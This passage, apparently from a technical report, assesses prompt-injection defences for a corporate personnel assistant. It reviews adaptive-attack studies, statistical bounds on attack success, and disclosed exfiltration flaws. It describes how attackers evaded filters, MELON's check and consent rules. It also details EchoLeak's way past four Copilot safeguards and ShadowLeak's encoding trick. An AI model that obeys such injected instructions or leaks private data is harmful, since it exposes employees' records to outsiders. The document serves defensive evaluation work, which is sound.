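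The automatic checks can also be wrong. For one of the Slack goals, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the attacker's tool call appears in the record of the run, even if a defence blocked the call. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) noticed this and corrected those results by hand.

AgentDojo comes with prewritten attack texts. Unless researchers replace them, it is a static benchmark, and a good score shows only that a defence resists those texts.

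### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues replaced the fixed texts with attacks fitted to each defence. They chose twelve published defences, and for most of them the original papers had reported attack success near zero. Some add wording to the prompt, some retrain the model and some filter its input. Two others plant a hidden check that an injection should disturb. The researchers tested eight defences on AgentDojo, two on whether users can obtain harmful content, and two on simpler text tasks.

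In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's responses and revised the most promising attempts. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts using feedback from the system, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In another, the attacking model learned from its scores, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. Nasr and colleagues also tried a method that uses the target model's internal numbers, but they found such methods unreliable and used it against only one defence.

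They set no deliberate limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and they assumed that the attacker might know its design. When they attacked a filter, their search had access to the filter's confidence score. A stranger who e-mails the personnel assistant would get no such feedback. But if the company uses a filter that anyone can download, the stranger can test attacks on a copy and send only the text that worked.

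The table shows the results of the search on AgentDojo for two models. Each attack figure is the percentage of the 80 attacked scenarios in which at least one of the search's queries succeeded. The scenarios excluded banking.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Fixed attack → search, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Fixed attack → search, GPT-5 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 |
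| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 75 | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73 | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39 | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39 | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72 | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59 | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 58 | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a 0% success rate after adding a filter would not show that the filter worked. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 81% with the Protect AI filter, so there was no sign that the filter helped.

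PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence, so some of its apparent strength may come from flagging too much. Protect AI's filter sometimes flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, so Nasr and colleagues left those goals out of its score. Those goals were disclosures, which are what the company most wants to know about.

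The MELON defence was easier to defeat when the attack search had a description of it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON attributes the calls to an injection. Against one model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about the second run. With a full description of MELON, it found texts that had different effects in the two runs and succeeded in 95%.

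Retrained models did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, but the search reached 96%. The attack on StruQ, the design with separate channels for prompt and data, succeeded in every case tried. Its goal was to make the model print a chosen word, so the result provides little direct evidence about payroll data, but it shows that the model can still take instructions from the data channel.

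Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries to reach their first success, depending on the model and defence. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may take longer to break. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because these fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They recommend testing such systems on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads.

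### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and tried again. The organisers didn't tell competitors the models' names or whether a defence was running, but the competitors beat every challenge.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search program both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the program attacked only once. Three people each tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

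The results of the same competition look very different when counted by submission. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. A vendor could report these figures as near-perfect protection, even though competitors broke every scenario. Submission rates are also a poor way to compare defences. With one Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when PromptGuard was running and 9.3% when it was not. Participants differed in skill, and some kept sending texts after finding one that worked, because the shortest won a prize. The higher rate therefore probably doesn't mean that the filter helped the attackers.

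Nasr and colleagues cite a large public competition from July 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, as evidence that skilled people routinely outdo automated attacks. The company should use both people and automated attacks, because a program can repeat its search after every release and people may find a route that nobody thought to program.

### Detectors and trained models under retest

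A few months earlier, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, had found similar weaknesses with smaller experiments. They retested StruQ and SecAlign, another method that retrains a model to ignore injected instructions. The original studies had relied mainly on one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues instead injected various tasks, such as classifying spam or answering exam questions, and scored the model's performance on them from 0 to 1.

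An existing method that optimises the attack text scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on the two benchmarks. Adapting it to imitate the special markers that StruQ reserves for the developer raised both scores to 1.00. Against SecAlign, adapting the attack raised its score from 0.24 to 0.46 on one benchmark and from 0.72 to 0.88 on the other. These runs used only 50 and 25 cases, so the figures are rough. Both defences also made the model worse at ordinary tasks, lowering its score on one benchmark from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

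Adapting an attack does not always strengthen it. Jia and colleagues added the same imitation markers to a simpler, hand-written attack, and its score against SecAlign fell slightly. They suspect the longer text confused the model. An adaptive attack may therefore fail only because the researchers adapted it badly.

They also tested two detectors with an ordinary attack. PromptGuard caught all the attacked texts, but on one benchmark it also flagged 89% of the clean ones. At that error rate, it would flag most harmless e-mails in the personnel assistant. The other detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect score on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacked texts above clean ones. That measure doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a text, and at the threshold it used, Attention Tracker missed 69% of the attacks on one benchmark. An attack optimised against Attention Tracker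 evaded it in 96% of cases on one benchmark and in every case on the other.

None of these tests measured disclosure. A model that classifies spam when it should be summarising a review has followed the wrong instruction, but it had no confidential information to disclose.

### Access rules inside the model

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to enforce permissions in the model's own computation. While a model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The method averages the activations from sample questions for each department to get that department's anchor. When someone from sales asks a question, the method measures how far the new activations are from the sales anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away,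 it refuses. If they are in between, the method shifts them towards the sales anchor and away from the anchors of departments that the user may not consult.

The test used 11,000 questions with separate reference answers for five departments. In the attacks, users pretended to hold another role. With an ordinary shared prompt, 89–92% of these attacks got past the permissions, depending on the model, compared with 8–10% with the new method.

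The 90% figure makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the shared prompt did not tell the model who was allowed to know what. When Zhang and colleagues wrote the access rules into the prompt, 28–31% of the attacks succeeded. With their method, attacks succeeded about a third as often as with written rules, which is still a real gain.

It is less clear that the attacks were adaptive. The paper's threat model allows an attacker to make unlimited queries and adjust his prompts as he goes. But the published measure is the share of role-impersonation prompts that succeed, and someone can write such a prompt without knowing that the anchors exist. An attacker targeting this method would search for wording that keeps the activations close to the permitted anchor while asking for another department's data. Without the results of such a search, the company should treat the 9% as a result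 for static attacks.

Even if the 9% figure is accurate, it is too high for payroll. An employee who can try a dozen stories has a good chance of finding one that works. None of them would work on the pay-record tool that looks up the record of whoever has signed in.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

Progent, a control outside the model, checks every tool call against rules that name a tool and limit its arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. If an employee asks the personnel assistant to send her payslip to her manager, a rule might allow the e-mail tool to send only to the manager's address. Progent would then block an e-mail to a stranger, even if an injected instruction caused the model to attempt it.

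Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection could fool this model too, so Progent uses a solver, a program that compares two sets of rules logically, to check whether a change would allow any new calls. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions and requires approval for any that add them.

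On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task completion about the same. In this test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every request for new permissions. When a careful person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so the review would take little of the user's time in these tasks.

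They also tried three adaptive attacks. In two, the attacker told the rule-writing model to allow the attacker's calls, and the third used an automated attack program. With every expansion still approved automatically, attack success rose only slightly.

Progent's scope matters more to the company than these percentages. In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues always allowed tools that only read non-sensitive information, so the test did not measure whether the agent read records it should have left alone. They also exclude attacks that change only the agent's written answer. A rule that fixes the recipient of a message may not restrict its body. If the mortgage adviser is the attacker, and the employee has asked the assistant to reply to him, an injection could add her salary to a reply that the rules allow.

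### A reproduction on a smaller model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent independently. They ran both the agent and the rule-writer on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, whereas the original study used GPT-4o. They wrote one adaptive attack, which presented the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised, and ran the whole experiment three times.

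| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The averages include the workspace tasks, on which no attack succeeded. The small model did not follow the injections in these tasks even without Progent, and when Narisetty and colleagues asked it directly to carry out the six attack goals used there, it could complete only three. Without the workspace tasks, the three averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

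The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one overall, probably because of its wording. Making the instruction sound routine may have helped it get past the rule-writer, but it also made the agent less likely to obey. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 points. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss this increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3). The numbers are still too small to show a real bypass.

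They also acknowledge that they used only eight user tasks from each set, left out the travel tasks because the model got stuck in long loops, and did not try automated optimisation or an attack that reaches its goal using only calls the rules already allow. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. With Progent, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% in these tests, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A stronger rule-writer might have blocked fewer legitimate calls.

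Progent's 2.6% attack success rate and the 90% and more that Nasr and colleagues achieved against filters and trained models do not show that controls outside the model withstand attack better than controls inside it, because Nasr and colleagues' attacker made up to 800 attempts per scenario and learned from each, while Progent's used a single template. Progent's design is a better reason to prefer its approach, since more persuasive wording cannot fool a check that only compares a recipient with a list. The attacker has to fool the model that writes the list, or find harm within what the list allows, and nobody has yet published a strong search for either against Progent.

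### Newer tests of information-flow defences

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) measures disclosure directly by counting the private items an attacker learns, including through paraphrases, confirmations and edits that give a fact away. The attacker deals openly with the user's assistant and tries to get private information out of it.

They first attacked a defence whose prompt tells the model to obtain consent whenever someone requests information. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9–3.0% of the private items, but three new attacks that did not look like requests for information extracted 43.8–75.6%. For instance, a colleague might invite the personnel assistant to complete its part of a shared document on pay, or ask it to tidy a list of real and invented salaries, so that the entries it keeps reveal which ones are real. The model did not treat these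 tasks as disclosures, so it did not apply the consent rule.

The paper's own defence, FLOWSEAL, labels records by where they came from and checks every write or share outside the model's conversation. Across eight attacks, it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. With live Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the new attacks extracted 34.7% of the items against a prompt-based defence and none against FLOWSEAL.

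FLOWSEAL still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, though that model does not see the conversation. The three new attacks exploit the weaknesses of prompt-based defences, so FLOWSEAL's low figures don't show how well this model would withstand an attack aimed at it. For example, it might fail to recognise a salary written in a disguised form.

The study also excludes prompt injection, partly because OpenAI reports six times fewer injection failures for GPT-5.6 Sol than for a model from four months earlier. That is a large improvement, but some failures remain, so the company would need other evidence about the stranger's e-mail.

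Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) include injections in their tests of *PACE*, a system that intercepts each tool call just before it runs. It traces whether untrusted text or protected data influenced the call, and checks whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. In the paper's threat model, an attacker succeeds by causing an irreversible action that nobody requested or by obtaining a secret. Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced agents' task completion by at most three percentage points.

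Those counts compare PACE with other defences, and a defence can rank first while still leaking. Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive search against 30 targets outside what the user had authorised, and no attack succeeded. However, all the experiments used a configuration that can restore a call after one of its checks has proposed blocking it. Li and colleagues prove their stronger guarantee for a different configuration, without that exception, so the company could not cite the proof and the test results as evidence about the same system. PACE's search for disguised secrets also covers only a fixed list of encodings, so it can miss a salary that the model has paraphrased or translated.

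Harder tasks may reveal the drawbacks of such controls. Narisetty and colleagues report that AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks that change as the agent works, retested Progent and CaMeL and found problems with choosing the right policy and with blocking legitimate work.

### What an experiment must report

The studies differ most in what they counted.

| Study | What counted as success | Did it measure disclosure? | Were the attacks adaptive? |
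|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | On AgentDojo, any attacker's goal | Only mixed with other actions | Yes, by program and by people |
| Jia and colleagues | The model performs the attacker's text task | No | Yes, for three of five defences |
| Zhang and colleagues | An answer outside the user's permissions | Yes | Unclear |
| Shi and colleagues | Any attacker's goal reached by a tool call | Only mixed with other actions | Yes, three attacks |
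| Narisetty and colleagues | Any attacker's goal on AgentDojo | Only mixed with other actions | Yes, one hand-written attack |
| Shim and colleagues | Private items that the attacker learns | Yes | Aimed at prompt-based defences |
| Li and colleagues | An unrequested irreversible action or a disclosed secret | Only mixed with other actions | Yes, in a small search |

Suppose a tester tells the company that attack success against its personnel assistant has fallen to 1%. Before that figure can support the flow claim, the tester's report has to say several more things:

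- How many attacks disclosed data, what they disclosed and to whom. The tester can look for marker records in replies, e-mails, web addresses and shared files, including in paraphrase.
- What the attackers knew about the defence, what feedback they received, how many attempts they made in each scenario and why they stopped.
- Whether the 1% is a share of submissions or of scenarios. If it is a share of submissions, one persistent attacker may have succeeded in every scenario.
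- How the same attacks fared with the defence switched off, and whether the model could carry out the attacker's goal when asked directly. If the undefended assistant also resisted everything, the test says nothing about the defence.
- How many ordinary tasks the assistant still completed, including context-dependent ones such as booking leave from an e-mailed request.
- Which model, rules and approval settings the tester used, and whether the company runs the same ones.
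- How the tester decided that an attack had succeeded, and how often a person who checked those decisions disagreed.

To support the access claim, the tester also has to log everything that enters the model's context during the attacks and compare it with what the signed-in user is allowed to read.

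## What a count of failed attacks can establish

Suppose a tester sends the personnel assistant 300 hostile e-mails, searches every reply and outgoing message for marker records, and finds none. The company wants to know what it can conclude about the next hostile e-mail. Statistics gives an exact answer if the attacks are independent draws from a single population, but real attacks often aren't.

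### The bound after a clean test

Let p be the chance that an attack discloses data. If p is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, all n of them fail with probability

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. Solving for p gives

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

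| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

If all 300 trial attacks fail, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed. If outsiders send its staff 500 of them a month, a success rate just under 1% would still mean nearly five leaks a month. A single success in the test raises the upper bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

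Small rates also add up when an attacker can try repeatedly. At least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. An assistant that resists 99% of attacks is therefore poorly protected against someone who can send it 100 e-mails.

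### Published rates for repeated attempts

Model developers now publish figures that show whether attempts really are independent. They appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Gray Swan took attacks from its public competition that had worked against several models, and measured how often an attacker succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two would be

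1 − 0.953^10 = 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 = 99%

Both measured figures are lower, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Repeated attempts soon break the easy scenarios, and further attempts at the hard ones achieve little. If attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the rest, the three figures would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the published ones. Other mixtures would fit too, including some in which the rate would rise above 63% after more than 100 attempts.

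Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same three figures to attacks on coding agents, but the figures don't match the coding results in Anthropic's card. The card reports 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts when the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting.

Anthropic's later cards count successes by attempt and by scenario, which allows a more direct check. In one test, an attack program made 200 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a graphical interface. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.54% chance of success, attacks would be expected to succeed in about nine scenarios. The success rate was instead about 7.5% in one scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average doesn't match the rate in any of them.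 If the personnel assistant resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded, an attacker making ten attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The table shows the same comparison for other tests. In the coding, interface and browsing rows, the models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Reported |
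|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's first benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

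An attacker who learns from each attempt should succeed more often than if the attempts were independent. The coding and interface tests used such attackers, so the differences between scenarios must have outweighed the effect of this learning.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios with two safeguards switched on, and none of the ten attempts in each scenario succeeded. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds in a new scenario of the same kind. The second figure is safer because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had one success in the same test, which gives a bound of 3.6% when counting scenarios. A difference of one scenario is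 not evidence that the newer model is better protected.

### Figures for the newest models

Gray Swan's newer benchmark builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government AI institutes. Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both within 15 attempts.

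Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the article adds, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

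OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show that Astra is about four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's card but 20.0% in Anthropic's. OpenAI reported results for 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Anthropic for 1,130 from one. Astra also ran with safeguards enabled, while the Claude models ran without them.

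### Why the bound covers only similar attacks

The formula assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the test attacks. Suppose an attacker could word an e-mail in a million ways, and 100 of them work. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 97% chance of seeing no successes. But once the attacker finds one of the 100, he can send it to every employee, and his success rate can be far higher than the one in 10,000 that the tester was trying to measure.

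The choice of attacks can even reverse a ranking of models, and so change which one a company would pick. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI generated its own attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

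OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in its GPT-Red evaluations, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so these attacks probably resemble ones that Astra saw in training. The result is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that Astra would resist an attacker with different methods. The choice of attacks can also make a model look worse. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on Gray Swan's benchmark are not directly comparable with other models' results, because competitors had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

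A model that resists every attack in one test can still fail when the attacks change. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's test of graphical interfaces, even after 200 attempts per scenario. The 200-attempt percentages in that table are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios. With no successes in 14 scenarios, the upper bound on the success rate is 19%, although the reported rate is 0.0%. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the next version, Opus 4.6, had a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic had announced plans to develop stronger attacks after the Opus 4.5 result, so the increase may come from a better attacker, a weaker model or both.

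Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life in one respect. The attack program practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each try. This argument is fair for a stranger who e-mails the personnel assistant, but weaker for an employee, who can use the assistant every day and see how it responds.

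### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so 1,000 computers running tests in parallel would need more than a century.

They also showed how little a clean record predicts for someone with no other evidence. In the simplest version, a person starts by treating every value of p as equally likely and then sees n clean trials. The chance that the next m trials are also clean is

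(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 e-mails without a successful attack, the company's chance of getting through the next 300 would be 301/601, or about one half, even if the attackers did not adapt. Better odds would require other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that development records or experience with similar products could provide enough additional evidence for aircraft software.

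Combining two defences does not reduce the testing needed to establish a very low failure rate. If two filters each miss one attack in 100, multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of one in 10,000, but this is valid only if the filters fail independently. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, also writing in 1993, made this point about programs written separately to back each other up. They argued that confirming independence at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly.

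Anthropic similarly assumes that the two safeguards in its browsing test fail independently. One inspects content before the model acts on it, and the other checks the model's proposed actions. Independence is more plausible here than for two filters reading the same e-mail, but a request that looks like ordinary work might get past both. The 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded can't establish independence, since they are compatible with a combined failure rate of up to 2.3%.

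The company has to rely on statistical testing only for the parts of its assistant where the outcome depends on what the model does. A reviewer can check other code, such as the pay-record tool, by reading it, so that code doesn't need millions of trials.

### What the counts are useful for

Comparing two versions of a system is much easier than proving that either has a very low failure rate. Anthropic tested four models in a browser with no safeguards, with its old safeguards and with improved ones, using about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each combination. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error around 8% would be about one percentage point, so the improved safeguards clearly lowered the rate for that model, while the old ones made no clear difference.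 The true margins are wider, because the attacker made up to 100 attempts in each environment, but the improved safeguards reduced the rate to between 1.4% and 2.4% for all four models.

Small changes take many trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 independent trials of each version. Running the same attacks on both versions helps, because she can ignore the attacks whose result did not change. Suppose 20 attacks had different results on the two versions, and 15 of them succeeded only against the new one. If the versions were equally resistant, a split at least that unfavourable to the new version would happen about 2% of the time, so she would have good reason to investigate before the release.

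The company can also estimate how often the enforcement layer will have to stop something. If the assistant handles N tasks and the model attempts a forbidden disclosure in a share q of them, the expected number of attempts is

N × q

Some improper disclosures will involve no attacker. OpenAI tested Astra on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even with a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of these tests, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, 10,000 equally difficult tasks would produce about 450 improper disclosures for the enforcement layer to stop.

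OpenAI designed those tasks to be difficult, so the company should measure the rate for its own assistant by logging every call the enforcement layer refuses. A sudden rise could mean that someone is attacking the assistant or that a new model behaves worse. The log will not include disclosures that the layer mistakenly allowed.

### Errors in grading

Large tests usually need an automated grader to decide whether each attack succeeded. Let s be the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The success rate that the tester sees is then

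s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the grader catches 95% of the successes but also wrongly flags 1% of the failures. The tester then measures a success rate of about 1.5%, and roughly two-thirds of the reported successes are false. When real successes are rare, even an accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms. A person can correct this with fairly little effort by checking the flagged runs.

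Successful attacks that the grader misses are a bigger problem for an assurance claim. If the grader recognises only a fraction s of disclosures and marks all n attacks as failures, the upper bound on the success rate becomes roughly 3/(n × s). With 300 attacks and a grader that recognises 80% of disclosures, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. This assumes the grader misses disclosures at random. If it never recognises a salary written in words or translated into another language, more trials will not reveal that kind of leak.

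The tester also has to test the grader that flags disclosures. To show with 95% confidence that it recognises more than 99% of them, she needs it to correctly flag every one of about 300 known disclosures. A resistant assistant may not produce that many, so she would have to write most of them herself, and those might be easier to recognise than real ones. Checking a sample of the unflagged runs by hand can also miss many leaks. If a reviewer reads 300 out of 30,000 and finds none, the rest could still contain nearly 300.

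Anthropic used another language model to grade its browser test of Opus 4.5. Anthropic says the grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes but missed almost no real successes, so the published attack success rates should be, if anything, too high. For Opus 5, Anthropic switched to a program that checks whether the injected action took place. This check is easier to trust when the attacker's goal leaves a definite trace, such as an e-mail to a known address.

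### When the model or its settings change

A bound applies only to the configuration tested, and a setting that seems minor can change the result a lot. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. In the browsing test, the success rate was 31.5% with extended thinking and 17.8% without it. The company therefore can't assume that more reasoning makes its assistant safer. It also can't rely on results from another kind of task. The attack success rate against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, was 0.45% in coding and 29.7% in browsing, both without safeguards.

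Comparing figures from different system cards is risky too. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. A lower number in a new card might reflect a changed test as well as a better model. To separate the two, the tester needs to run the old attacks with the old grader on both versions of the model, while adding new attacks to each test.

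If the provider updates the model, the company's count of clean trials restarts because the earlier trials tested a different system. Their results still help the tester decide where to look for problems. If the company runs 300 trials on each release, it can claim a bound no tighter than about 1% for each, even after ten clean releases in a row, unless it has separate grounds for thinking that the versions behave alike.

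## Data leaks found in deployed assistants

Clean test results cannot rule out attacks that no tester tried. Security researchers also look for flaws in assistants that people already use, and usually publish them after the vendor has fixed them. Six flaws published in 2025 and 2026 show how private data could leak from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI products.

### One e-mail to Microsoft 365 Copilot

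Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only people inside an organisation can use it, but anyone can send those people e-mail. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how security researchers at Aim Labs used one e-mail to extract data from Copilot's context, which could include the whole chat history and anything Copilot had fetched for the user. The user only had to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the e-mail, without clicking on anything.

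The attack got past four safeguards:

- A classifier should have caught the injected instructions. The researchers worded the e-mail as if they were addressing its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier missed it.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, because a web address can carry data. The filter did not recognise a less common way of writing links. It also missed images written that way, and a browser loads images without a click.
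- The web page let the browser load images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.
- Copilot normally cites the messages it has used. An instruction in the e-mail stopped it from citing that one.

The attacker also needed Copilot to find the e-mail. The researchers assumed that Copilot's search would split the message into pieces and index each one, so they wrote a long message with many sections to give it more chances of matching a question. Each section repeated the instructions under a heading that presented it as a guide to a different subject. The subjects included staff onboarding and leave of absence, which employees would ask the personnel assistant about.

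Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data that the text's author could not read. This is an instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem. None of the four safeguards checked whether mailbox data was about to leave. Labels like those in FIDES would have allowed such a check, whatever the format of the link.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to do anything to get the fix. Ravia does not say which of the four gaps Microsoft closed, so a customer cannot tell from his account whether the Teams address still forwards requests.

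### Three more ways out

In September 2025 the security firm Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports that the agent had access to a user's Gmail account. Hidden instructions in one e-mail made it collect sensitive information from the inbox and send it to the attacker's server. The researchers told the agent to encode the data as a "security measure", and the encoding made the data look harmless, according to Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent*. Radware reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it by early August.

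In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the request, so her company could have logged it, though only as a request to a Microsoft address. ShadowLeak instead sent the data from OpenAI's servers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data* points out that firewalls and protection on the user's device therefore did not help.

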